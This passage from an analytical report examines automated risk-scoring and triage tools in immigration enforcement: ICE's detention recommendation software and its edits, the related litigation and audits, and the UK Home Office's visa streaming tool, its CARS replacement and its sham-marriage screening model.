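The RCA could originally recommend release under supervision, detention with the option of paying a bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. When it recommended a bond, it set the amount at $1,000 for each point on the two scores combined, so 7 points for danger and 2 for flight meant a bond of $9,000.

The rules below applied to people who had no special vulnerability, no previous removal order and no charge that made detention mandatory. "Detain" means detention without bond.

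| Danger | Flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
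| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

Bond had disappeared by February 2015. A data analysis that the New York Civil Liberties Union filed in court (NYCLU 2020) gives the same approximate date.

The table understates the changes, because ICE also moved the thresholds and altered the points. In 2012, two recent traffic offences earned 4 points, which counted as low danger. In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3, so the same two offences counted as medium danger. In February 2015 it cut most traffic offences to zero points, which helped people who had driven without a licence in states that would not issue them one.

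The flight score changed most in 2015. President Obama had announced new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals, and ICE rewrote the score to match. Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high flight risk. Community ties could subtract at most 6 points, so a recent arrival with every recognised tie still had 8, at the top of the medium band. A history of absconding no longer counted.

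The supervisor's screen still showed "flight risk", although the underlying number now mostly reflected a policy of concentrating enforcement on recent arrivals. A government may choose that policy, but when someone crossed the border does not show whether they will attend a hearing. Evans and Koulish cite studies finding that most people in removal proceedings do attend.

### What the officer and the supervisor did

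The officer who runs the assessment records whether they agree with the recommendation and can add comments. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The supervisor's screen shows the two risk levels, the recommendation and basic facts about the person. Supervisors can open the list of individual factors but do not have to. They must write a justification if they override the recommendation, but not if the RCA has left the decision to them.

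Detainees have to request a bond hearing, and many have no lawyer to do it for them. Immigration judges refused bond in about 54% of these hearings between 2001 and early 2020. The supervisor's decision was therefore often final in practice.

Figures from the first weeks of national use show how far supervisors departed from the software.

| Outcome | Software's recommendation | Supervisors' decision |
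|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Left to supervisor | 20% | – |

Supervisors were much stricter than the software about bond, but they released far more people than it recommended. The software hardly ever recommended release in those weeks because a person needed several community ties to get a low flight-risk score.

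### How overrides changed the software

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the software's recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing, for which the software had been recommending bond. The second most common was drunk driving. Supervisors refused the bond the software had suggested in roughly 30% of those cases.

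The DHS inspector general examined the RCA in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015). According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, the inspector general found that the software made no recommendation in nearly 20% of cases in its first year, and that officers overrode nearly 22% of its decisions. After ICE changed the scoring in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6%.

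ICE had edited the software to agree with the officers, so the fall in overrides does not show that officers had come to trust it or that its predictions had improved. In a January 2014 memo, ICE headquarters told field offices that the changes would bring the scores closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, so supervisors would need fewer overrides. ICE raised the points for drug possession because supervisors were detaining people with criminal records. Evans and Koulish found no sign that people the RCA had rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes after release.

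Overall, the 2014 edits made the software more lenient towards people with strong community ties and no criminal record, and more severe towards many people with convictions. They gave more weight to community ties, cut the points for petty theft, and changed the software to recommend release for people rated as a low danger and a medium flight risk, whose cases had previously gone to a supervisor.

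Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined how officers' disagreement and the software's rules affected each other. They analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the scoring rules. They compared how often officers "dissented", or objected in writing to the software's recommendation, in cases it rated a low danger and cases it rated a high danger.

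Under the version in use around the 2012 election, officers dissented in an estimated 32.6% of low-danger cases and 17.8% of high-danger ones. Under the version used from May 2015 until the 2016 election, the estimated rates were 20.3% and 1.7%. Officers dissented less overall and had almost stopped questioning "high" ratings. Most of the remaining dissent concerned people whom the software rated low-danger.

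Koulish and Calvo then used a method called Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists often apply to pay gaps between groups. It divides a gap into a part explained by recorded differences between the cases and a part left unexplained. The unexplained part grew from 4.7 percentage points in the early version to 9.9 in the later one. They call this part "punitive bias". That reading is plausible, but the method can't establish it, because the unexplained part also includes the effects of anything about the cases that the data left out. An objection in a low-danger case may also be a request for leniency, for instance where the software recommended detaining someone for flight risk alone.

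The timing of officers' dissent is harder to explain by the facts of individual cases. Dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring rules had not changed. On 26 September 2016 the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump. Dissent in low-danger cases averaged 26% over the surrounding weeks, but it reached 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Each daily figure comes from roughly a hundred cases, and the estimated effect of the endorsement is only just statistically significant by the usual test. Even so, a change in the danger detainees posed is unlikely to explain so large a rise in two days.

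The Obama administration intended the RCA to nudge officers towards fewer detentions. Instead, according to Koulish and Calvo, officers' disagreement with the software led to changes in it. The *Social Science Quarterly* version of their study, *The Human Factor* (2021), reports that wider gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring updates.

An override is supposed to correct a mistake in one case, but ICE treated overrides as evidence that the scoring was wrong, without checking whether the people concerned had absconded or offended. Once the software matched the officers' preferences, their decisions were no longer recorded as overrides and needed no justification. The low override rate of 7.6% made the system look accurate, but it mainly measured how often officers agreed with the software.

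### The removal of release in 2017

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the software's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut the number of referrals by two-thirds, and the software began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. According to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018), an ICE spokesman confirmed to Reuters that the agency had removed the release option and said that staff could still override the software.

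In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) tested how much that power to override mattered. He used regression discontinuity in time, which compares outcomes just before and just after a sudden change. The people ICE arrested in the first days of June 2017 should have resembled those it arrested a week later, so if releases drop abruptly at the date of the edit, the edit is the likely cause, provided that nothing else relevant changed that day.

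The chance of release, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Out of every 1,000 people, ICE now kept about 50 in detention whom it would have released a few days earlier.

If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have begun to override the software much more often, because it now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. But the probability that an officer overrode a detention recommendation rose only slightly, and supervisors offset part of that increase by becoming more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

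Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. They had not been following the software, so automation bias is a poor explanation for what happened after the edit. Hausman contrasts the officers with judges who set bail in criminal cases. In one study he cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. He knew of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

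A made-up example shows how officers can reject most recommendations to release people and still depend on them. Suppose the software recommends release for 100 people, and officers release 40 and reject the advice for the other 60. After the edit, the software recommends detention for all 100, and officers override it twice, so releases fall from 40 to 2. The officers were sceptical of leniency throughout, but they had relied on the software's recommendation for most of the 40 releases.

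This fits selective adherence better than general deference, though the officers' position in the agency may matter as much as their beliefs. Hausman points out that bail judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors. Once the tool stopped recommending release, an officer who wanted to free someone had to persuade a supervisor who was increasingly likely to refuse. An officer could therefore have detained someone they privately thought should go free. Experiments on officials can separate the effect of this pressure from that of officers' own beliefs better than agency records can.

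ICE changed the flight scores, the referrals and the release option together, so Hausman could not measure the effect of each. The data contained no demographic information, so he could not tell whether the edit affected some nationalities more than others. Koulish's *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), which examined New York, found that officers were already dissenting from release recommendations in February 2017. That earlier trend does not undermine Hausman's result, because a gradual change in attitude would not produce a sudden drop in June.

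Above the Law exaggerated when it wrote that the edit caused detentions to triple in 2017. Evans and Koulish, drawing on Reuters, report the tripling for people with no criminal history. If releases fall from 10% to 5%, the share of people detained rises only from about 90% to 95%. Most of any tripling must have had another cause, such as more arrests.

Losing half of an already small chance of release was serious for the people affected. ICE had made a new detention policy without announcing it, by editing software, and the officials who were supposed to review the software's output carried out the policy.

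### *Velesaca v. Decker*

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained records in 2018 showing that ICE's New York office had almost stopped releasing people. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that the office had adopted a "no-release policy" that violated due process and a federal law requiring an individual decision about each person (The Intercept, 2020). A lawyer from The Bronx Defenders said that people were detained for weeks or months without learning the real reason.

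Newsday gives the figures that a federal judge later relied on.

| Period | Released | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The plaintiffs said that ICE detained even people with a low flight risk. Releases fell much more steeply in New York than nationally, where Hausman found that they halved. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because the first period in the New York figures covers more than four years, while Hausman looked at decisions made close to the time of the edit. Still, the RCA edit applied everywhere, so it does not easily explain why one office released almost nobody. Local managers and officers probably went further than the software required.

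In 2020 the court issued an injunction ordering ICE to consider release or bond in every case where the law allowed it. The plaintiffs' lawyers said ICE defied the injunction, and they went back to court to enforce it. The parties settled in March 2022.

The settlement addressed nearly every weakness of the review process. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* sets out its terms. Officers had to consider releasing each person, including on bond or with remote monitoring, and take account of vulnerabilities such as disability. When they set a bond, they had to consider what the person could afford. They also had to attend training, document how they had assessed each person and give each detainee a form explaining their rights. ICE had to send data regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

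The data showed almost no change. Most of the period from March 2022 to February 2025 fell under the Biden administration, so the failure did not depend on Trump's return to office. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) gives a detention rate of 99.8% between January 2024 and February 2025, which suggests that the office became even stricter towards the end of the period.

The lawyers filed a motion to enforce the settlement in March 2025. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in their favour in the second half of the year, writing that the New York office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement. He ordered ICE to meet the lawyers and agree a compliance plan. He also extended the original three-year monitoring period by a day for every day that ICE remained in breach, so the agency could not avoid supervision by delaying.

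This record gives little reason to hope that better procedures will repair human review. The officers had training, forms and a court order to consider release, yet they released fewer than one person in 100. The duty to report data did not change their decisions, but it was more useful because it gave the judge figures that ICE could not explain away by pointing to its completed forms.

### The audit of releases and the 2025 bond policy

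The inspector general reviewed the RCA again in 2024 and was mainly concerned about releases. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the software recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3%. Of those released, 11,608 were rated a high flight risk and 328 a high danger. The auditors sampled 266 releases and found that officials had not properly justified 190 of them.

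The auditors reasonably asked for better explanations when ICE released people it had rated as dangerous. But they sampled only releases, so they could not find people whom ICE had detained without good reason. Such an audit gives officers another reason to accept a recommendation to detain.

The audit also found that ICE had often not used the software at all. The agency carried out no assessment for 43% of the people it detained in fiscal year 2022 and 33% in 2023. *Detained by Design*, an article by Abhilasha Khanal in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's law journal (AILA, 2026), reports these figures and cites the 3% release rate as evidence of "blind reliance" on the software. The release rate is weak evidence for that, because the RCA automatically recommends detention for many people whom the law requires ICE to detain. An officer who detains them may be following the law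 without considering the score.

In 2025 the government adopted a policy of denying bond to people who had entered the country without inspection, meaning without presenting themselves to a border official. Under the RCA's own rules, this policy probably leaves the score with very little influence on their cases. When the software classes someone as subject to mandatory detention before a removal order, it recommends detention regardless of their scores or any special vulnerability. It uses the danger score only to suggest a security level.

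ICE had already made a similar change for expedited removal in 2013, when it rewrote the rules so that the software automatically recommended detention without bond for people in that procedure and officers no longer had to complete the full assessment. If ICE handles people who entered without inspection in the same way, neither score can affect whether it detains them. The scores could still matter for others, such as people who arrived on a visa and overstayed. The policy would also reduce the number of people protected by the New York settlement, which covers only those the law allows ICE to release.

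### The Hurricane Score

ICE uses a different score for people it has released under supervision. Its Alternatives to Detention programme checks that they comply with their immigration proceedings, and staff periodically review how closely to monitor each person. One factor they consider is the Hurricane Score, a rating from 1 to 5 of how likely the person is to abscond. Unlike the RCA, the score is produced by a machine-learning model trained on past cases.

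In principle, ICE could test this score much more easily than it could test the RCA. It knows which people under supervision absconded, so it could check whether those with a 5 did so more often than those with a 1.

Even this test could give misleading results. If staff monitor someone more closely because of a high score, the monitoring may prevent the person from absconding, and a correct prediction will then look wrong. The past cases also come from people whom ICE chose to release, so they provide little evidence of how the people it detained would have behaved.

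Khanal reports that ICE does not disclose the model's inputs, their weights or how the model changes over time. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the score or measure its errors. A person whose supervision becomes stricter cannot find out whether a mistake in their file was the cause.

Khanal argues that the score should have no place in asylum and other protection cases, partly because it ignores people's individual circumstances and vulnerabilities. That claim is difficult to establish while the inputs remain secret. Khanal also warns that a model trained on past enforcement may reproduce its biases, for example against nationalities that ICE has pursued more heavily. This could happen if the training data recorded officers' decisions. It would be less of a problem if the data recorded only whether people absconded, although officers who watch one group more closely will also notice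 more of its violations. ICE could settle much of this by publishing error rates for different groups.

### Whether a better-governed score could help

Chugh argues that a well-governed risk score could strengthen due process, and the history of the RCA gives the idea some support. Unlike an officer's private impression, a score has written rules and produces a record that others can examine. Evans and Koulish could identify the point at which two traffic offences became a medium danger because it was written in a table. Hausman could measure the effect of the 2017 edit because ICE had stored the recommendation and the decision in each case.

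Showing detainees their scores would also have exposed at least one legal error. Congress did not require detention for people facing removal charges for domestic violence or for violating a protection order. The RCA classed them as subject to mandatory detention anyway. They were told in their paperwork that they could not ask a judge to review it, and some may have believed this. A lawyer with access to the rules could have found the mistake quickly and had it corrected for everyone.

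The RCA did little to make decisions more consistent, which is another possible benefit of such a tool. ICE told supervisors from the start that the software did not replace local bond policy. Some offices automatically detained anyone with a drunk-driving charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The software left many medium-risk cases to supervisors, who could follow local custom without giving a reason.

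ICE did not test the factors against what people did after release, publish each change to the scoring before using it, or show detainees and immigration judges the score and the reasons for it. Good governance would have required all three. These measures would have made it difficult to present a person's date of arrival as evidence of flight risk, or to remove the release option without public debate.

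They would not have been enough in New York, where the injunction and the settlement required officers to consider each person individually, and the settlement gave outside lawyers the data to check whether they did. The office still detained almost everyone, and the order to comply came more than three years after the settlement. Chugh's argument is therefore strongest where someone outside the agency can act on the score quickly. An immigration judge who saw the score at an automatic hearing within days of the arrest could release a person whom ICE had rated low-risk. Under the existing system, that person must request a hearing, often without a lawyer, and the judge does not see the rating.

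## Traffic-light sorting of British visa and marriage applications, from 2015

In 2015 the Home Office began using software, which it called the streaming tool, to grade visa applications green, amber or red before an official decided them. The grade affected how long an official spent on a case, what extra checks the applicant faced and when a manager had to look at the decision. Unlike ICE's detention software, the tool did not recommend an outcome. The department was processing about 2.9 million visa applications a year, over three-quarters of them from visitors. It was also moving the work from local visa sections to a few large centres, where fewer officials had first-hand knowledge of the applicant's country.

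### How the grades worked

David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). After a clerk entered an application, the software worked through a series of yes/no questions based on data about known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had complied with visa conditions before. Amber meant that the evidence was limited or evenly balanced, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. Istanbul also had a "super green" grade for cases that needed little or no judgement, which junior officials could decide.

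The Home Office confirmed in a letter during later litigation that nationality was one of the inputs. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the department kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants with those nationalities automatically received a red grade. Other nationalities could contribute to an amber or red grade when combined with other factors, but the department did not reveal how the factors were weighted.

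British equality law normally forbids public bodies from treating people less favourably because of their nationality, but a minister can authorise officials to examine applications from particular nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which permitted only closer scrutiny.

The daily targets at Croydon show what closer scrutiny meant. The times below assume a working day of just over seven hours.

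| Grade | Visit visa decisions per official per day | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | About 6 minutes |
| Amber | 35 | About 12 minutes |
| Red | 25 | About 17 minutes |

Officials used some of the extra time on amber and red cases to verify documents, telephone employers or interview sponsors in Britain. An official needed a manager's approval to grant a red application. Managers also checked refusals of green applications, but they only had to check occasional samples of decisions that matched the grade. As with ICE's supervisors, disagreeing with the software took more work than agreeing with it. A wrongful refusal of a red applicant could easily go out without a second official seeing it.

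### What the inspectors found in 2017

Croydon gave Bolt its visit visa decisions for January and February 2017.

| Grade | Applications | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

Officials refused red applicants 14 times as often as green ones, but that gap does not show how much the grade influenced them. An accurate tool would put more ineligible people in the red queue, where closer checks would find more of them. Officials may also have refused some people because they were graded red. A second review by people who could not see the grades could have separated these effects, but Bolt reports none.

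Applications to settle in Britain followed a different pattern. Croydon granted 72% of those rated red but only 62.5% of those rated amber, so officials were clearly not just following the colours. Their target was 12 settlement decisions a day, which left them far more time to form their own view.

Bolt warned of "a risk that the streaming tool becomes a de facto decision-making tool". He did not find that this had already happened, although the UK Human Rights Blog later reported that he had. He was most worried about green cases, because officials decided them quickly and managers did not check those that were granted. He was also concerned that officials might look for evidence that supported the grade and neglect evidence against it. He called this confirmation bias, which is close to automation bias.

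Some of what his inspectors saw supported the warning. Staff told them that the grade was only a guide, but managers appeared to use it to defend particular decisions that the inspectors disputed. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) quotes a Home Office manager who later recalled that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". This was an exaggeration, since officials in Croydon granted almost half of the red visit applications.

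Officials had little time for each decision, even by the department's own targets. In October and November 2016, officials in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day each, or just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers said borrowed staff and slightly longer working days might partly explain the figure.

Poor records made the decisions hard to check. The inspectors examined 409 decisions at the two centres and could not confirm from the surviving documents that 81 of them were reasonable. In 13 Croydon cases, officials had justified granting the visa with nearly identical paragraphs, which mentioned the green grade and a low risk assessment but nothing specific to the applicant. In an amber case, the note listed extra checks as completed by an official when nobody had done any.

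Extra checks did not always help honest applicants either. A delivery driver living in Israel applied to bring his wife and son on a five-day trip that his employer, a large soft drinks company, was giving to 700 staff and relatives. Officials contacted the employer, which confirmed everything he had said. They still refused him, partly because he had not proved that the company could afford the trip. After the inspectors objected, the Home Office reversed the refusal, but the group had already travelled. The employer then declined to pay for a separate visit, and officials refused him again.

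Managers had little capacity to catch such mistakes. In those two months, Croydon officials went against the grade in more than 3,600 visit visa cases by refusing green applicants or granting red ones. With five managers in post instead of the agreed eight, that came to over 700 cases per manager. The managers had no time to sample other decisions. One official told inspectors that they had never received feedback and so assumed all their decisions were correct.

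Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its checks to deal with confirmation bias in green cases. It accepted three of his five recommendations in full and two in part, and kept using the tool.

### The feedback loop

The Home Office could put a nationality on the suspect list if it associated that nationality with many "adverse events". These included overstaying, working illegally and having a visa application refused. The department therefore used its own past refusals as evidence that later applicants from the same country were risky.

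Suppose nationalities A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 10% of each group are ineligible. The Home Office grades A red and B green. Officials scrutinise applicants from A more heavily and refuse 20% of them. They refuse 4% of applicants from B, close to Croydon's rate for green cases, and all of the refusals from B are correct.

| | A (red) | B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 100 | 100 |
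| Refusals, counted as adverse events | 200 | 40 |
| Eligible people refused | At least 100 | 0 |
| Ineligible people given visas | Possibly 0 | 60 |

A now has five times as many adverse events as B, although its applicants were no less eligible. On these figures A stays on the list and B stays off it, so the next 1,000 applicants from each country are treated as the previous ones were. Some of the 60 ineligible people from B may overstay and add to its total, but even if all of them did and the authorities caught every one, B would have only 100 adverse events, half of A's total.

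More accurate decisions would not remove the problem entirely. If officials refused exactly the 100 ineligible applicants from A, A would still have 100 refusals against 40 for B, because officials had looked harder at A. A fixed set of rules and a regular count of refusals are enough to produce the loop, even without prejudiced officials or machine learning.

Leaving refusals out of the count would stop officials' mistakes from feeding back into the list. But it could make A look too safe, because refused applicants never get the chance to overstay. A better test would send a random sample of applicants from A through the ordinary green process and compare the results with B's. While the list and the figures behind it remained secret, outsiders could not measure how many nationalities the loop had kept on it.

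### The judicial review of 2020

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in June 2020 with help from the digital rights group Foxglove, according to Trendall (2020) in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. They asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and to stop the Home Office using it until the department had reviewed it properly.

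JCWI mainly argued that the tool directly discriminated on grounds of race, which in the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the charity's barristers, adds that JCWI called the tool irrational because of the feedback loop. Foxglove also argued that the Home Office had not done the impact assessment that data protection law required.

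The ministerial authorisation was the department's obvious defence to the discrimination claim. JCWI and Foxglove replied that it covered only closer scrutiny, whereas a red grade also made officials more likely to refuse. They pointed to the difference in success rates between red and green applications. A court would have had to decide whether officials refused more red applications because they had examined them more closely or because the grade itself influenced them, and the published rates were not enough to determine which.

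Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm* reported that the Home Office at first maintained that it "complies fully" with the law. On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The suspension took effect on 7 August. In the letter, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, the department promised to assess the new system's effects on equality and data protection and to finish the redesign by 30 October.

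Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim" and called it Britain's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. The Home Office said it did not accept the allegations, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. JCWI got the halt it asked for, but no judge ruled on any of its arguments, so the case set no precedent. Applicants whom the tool had graded red had no judgment they could use to challenge their refusals, and the Home Office remained free to use nationality again.

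### The replacement and the return of nationality

The first replacement was a manual checklist with four items:

- The applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in a European country on a specified list, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost them no more than 10% of their annual income.
- They or their sponsor had been in work for two years.
- They planned to stay for less than a month.

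Anyone who met at least three of the criteria went to a junior official as "non-complex", and everyone else went to a more senior official as "complex". The sorting did not use nationality directly, but the criteria probably favoured people from richer countries.

In his 2023 report, David Neal, by then chief inspector, wrote that guidance of 30 October 2021 brought back a nationality list, less than 15 months after the suspension. He also recorded an update to the ministerial list in April 2021. In November 2021 the Home Office partly automated the checklist as a rules-based tool, which it named the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

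A nationality can now join the list because many of its citizens have claimed asylum in Britain, or because officials have refused many of its citizens' applications on grounds concerned with false information. A forged bank statement is better evidence than an official's general doubts, but the second criterion still keeps a narrower version of the feedback loop, because officials find more forgeries where they look for them. In one week, staff in Croydon identified 80 to 100 forgeries among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, a notable increase on the period before CARS.

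CARS compares each application with "risk profiles", which combine nationality with other details. Neal's inspectors examined 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applicants to the complex queue. Most were quite specific, but one applied to everyone of a particular nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by noting that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The profile would also send people like the other 94% to the slower queue.

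Of the standard-fee applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officials decided 92% of the non-complex ones within the standard 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. For cases that a junior official had moved from the non-complex queue to the complex one, the figure was 30%.

Neal found that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and that officials generally decided applications on their merits. His inspectors judged that CARS had sent 96 of 100 sampled applications to the correct queue. This figure measures how well the system followed its own rules, so it does not establish whether applicants it classed as complex were more likely to break the conditions of a visa.

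It is less clear whether the queue influenced decisions. The inspectors saw no sign of influence in 81% of the sampled files. In the other 19%, the official had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was a standard phrase, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an official of the correct grade had handled the case. Officials told the inspectors that they ignored the routing, but the report gives no refusal rates by queue, so readers cannot use it to check this claim as they could use Bolt's table to question the earlier tool.

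The queue also limits what the first official can do. Under the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), junior officials may grant a visa but not refuse one. If they have doubts, they must pass the case to a senior colleague. Neal found that the cases they passed on did not count towards their target of 40 to 50 decisions a day, which gave them a reason to grant doubtful applications. Only the senior officials who handle complex cases can refuse, and their target is 25 decisions a day.

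Some staff had also built their own systems outside CARS. One centre kept a shared digital notebook that, in the inspectors' view, contained unofficial risk profiles, some based on characteristics that equality law protects. Officials at one centre had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this. Removing or limiting nationality rules in a tool therefore does not stop officials from applying their own.

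The formal safeguards also had gaps, although one manager described the process as "legally bulletproof". Every risk profile had an equality impact assessment, but the assessment of CARS as a whole was about six months overdue for review and did not cover an age-based rule that the department was already using. Five of the ten profile assessments that inspectors read closely cited Wikipedia for statistics.

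The Home Office accepted all five of Neal's recommendations, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office*. New rules introduced in April 2023 forbid officials to base a decision on the routing. They also require centres to check each month whether a random 10% of people who received visas complied with the visa terms. These checks can reveal visas granted by mistake, but the rules provide no similar check for mistaken refusals.

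The Home Office extended CARS from visitor visas to student visas in August 2023 (UK Visas and Immigration, *Complexity application routing solution (study)*, 2023). In April 2025 it issued guidance for marriage and family visas (Home Office, *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)*, 2025) and for relatives joining refugees in Britain. By 2026 the streaming tool has been out of use for six years, and the routing system that replaced it covers several of the main visa routes. The Home Office does not appear to have announced any plan to withdraw CARS.

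### The model that flags sham marriages

The Home Office uses a different kind of triage tool to look for sham marriages, in which a couple marries to get round immigration controls. When a couple subject to those controls gives notice of a marriage, the registrar refers them to the department, which decides whether to investigate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reports that the Home Office automated part of this work in March 2015 and introduced a machine-learning model in April 2019. Developers trained the model on three years of referrals and the department's conclusions about them.

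The model rates each couple green, which is a pass, or red, which is a fail and leads to an investigation. The investigation can be intrusive even for couples who are eventually cleared. Couples under investigation have to provide more information and often have to attend an interview and accept home visits, according to the Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)*. If they refuse, they cannot marry.

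The Home Office says that nationality is not an input. Yet a graph in its own equality impact assessment shows large differences between nationalities.

| Nationality of one partner | Couples who failed |
|---|---|
| Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian | 20% to 25% |
| Pakistani | About 15% |
| Indian | About 10% |

The assessment said that couples from some countries were more likely to have the combination of features that the model associated with sham marriages, but that this was not in itself indirect discrimination. A rule that applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification.

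Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, explained in evidence to a tribunal how bias could enter a model that never receives a person's nationality. The model uses registrars' observations, and registrars may report some couples as behaving oddly because their customs are unfamiliar. Past investigators may also have looked harder at certain couples. If they believed that a ten-year age gap was a strong sign of a sham and investigated those couples more thoroughly than couples five years apart, they would uncover more shams among them even if the true rates were the same. The model would learn that the age gap predicts shams, and would then fail more couples from countries where such gaps are common.

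The true rate of sham marriages may differ between nationalities, so none of this proves that the model is wrong about Albanian or Greek couples. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor at York, compared the failure rates with data on how many people of each nationality live in Britain, but the size of a community does not show its rate of sham marriages. It would be more useful to know how many flagged couples of each nationality turned out to be genuine, though knowing that the model flagged a couple may bias investigators. Investigating a random sample of couples rated green would also show how many shams the model misses.

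### The attempt to obtain the criteria

In November 2020, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for information about the model under the Freedom of Information Act. The Home Office released a redacted equality assessment. By the time the case reached a tribunal, the department had disclosed three of the model's eight criteria: unusual behaviour noticed by the registrar, the number of journeys the couple had made together and the age difference between them. It withheld the other five, saying that disclosure would help people arrange sham marriages. The Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information, agreed in July 2022.

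The charity appealed, asking for the names of the criteria but not their weights. It argued that a couple who knew the names still could not predict how the model would classify them. Some criteria might also be facts that nobody can change. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2023). The judges thought that people could adapt their behaviour or answers if they knew the criteria, and that the public interest in preventing crime outweighed the case for openness.

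The tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that publishing the criteria would reduce it or help anyone understand it. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the evidence of Binns, who explained that outsiders need to know a model's inputs to judge why it disadvantages a group and whether a fairer input would work. The judges also suggested that the charity could bring a discrimination claim without the list, since it had already shown the disparity. They did not rule on whether the model broke equality law, because the case concerned only access to information.

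The tribunal also counted human review against disclosure, reasoning that the process was not solely automated because a registrar began it and an official's investigation determined the outcome. This is correct about the final decision on a marriage. But the model's output determines which couples are investigated, and an official's later involvement does not spare a genuine couple the burden of the investigation.

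On 17 February 2023 the Public Law Project announced that it had sent the Home Office a formal letter threatening a separate legal challenge, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public Law Project announces legal challenge against Home Office algorithm*. In *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the charity argued, among other grounds, that the Home Office had no ministerial authorisation to profile couples by nationality, and that the Immigration Act 2014 required the home secretary, acting through officials, to decide which couples to investigate and did not allow a machine-learning model to do so. The Home Office declined to comment on the specifics, according to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*.

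No judgment on those arguments appears to have followed. The Home Office does not appear to have published the five remaining criteria or announced that it has stopped using the model, so it is unclear whether the model is still in use in 2026.

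## Recommendation software in British immigration enforcement, 2016 to 2026

The Home Office also uses software to choose which people already in Britain its enforcement staff should deal with next. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches the department's records, picks out people who meet set conditions and recommends an action, such as preparing someone's removal. It is rules-based, like the system that routes visa applications. The department piloted it in 2016, tested a live version in October 2018 and has added rules since 2019.

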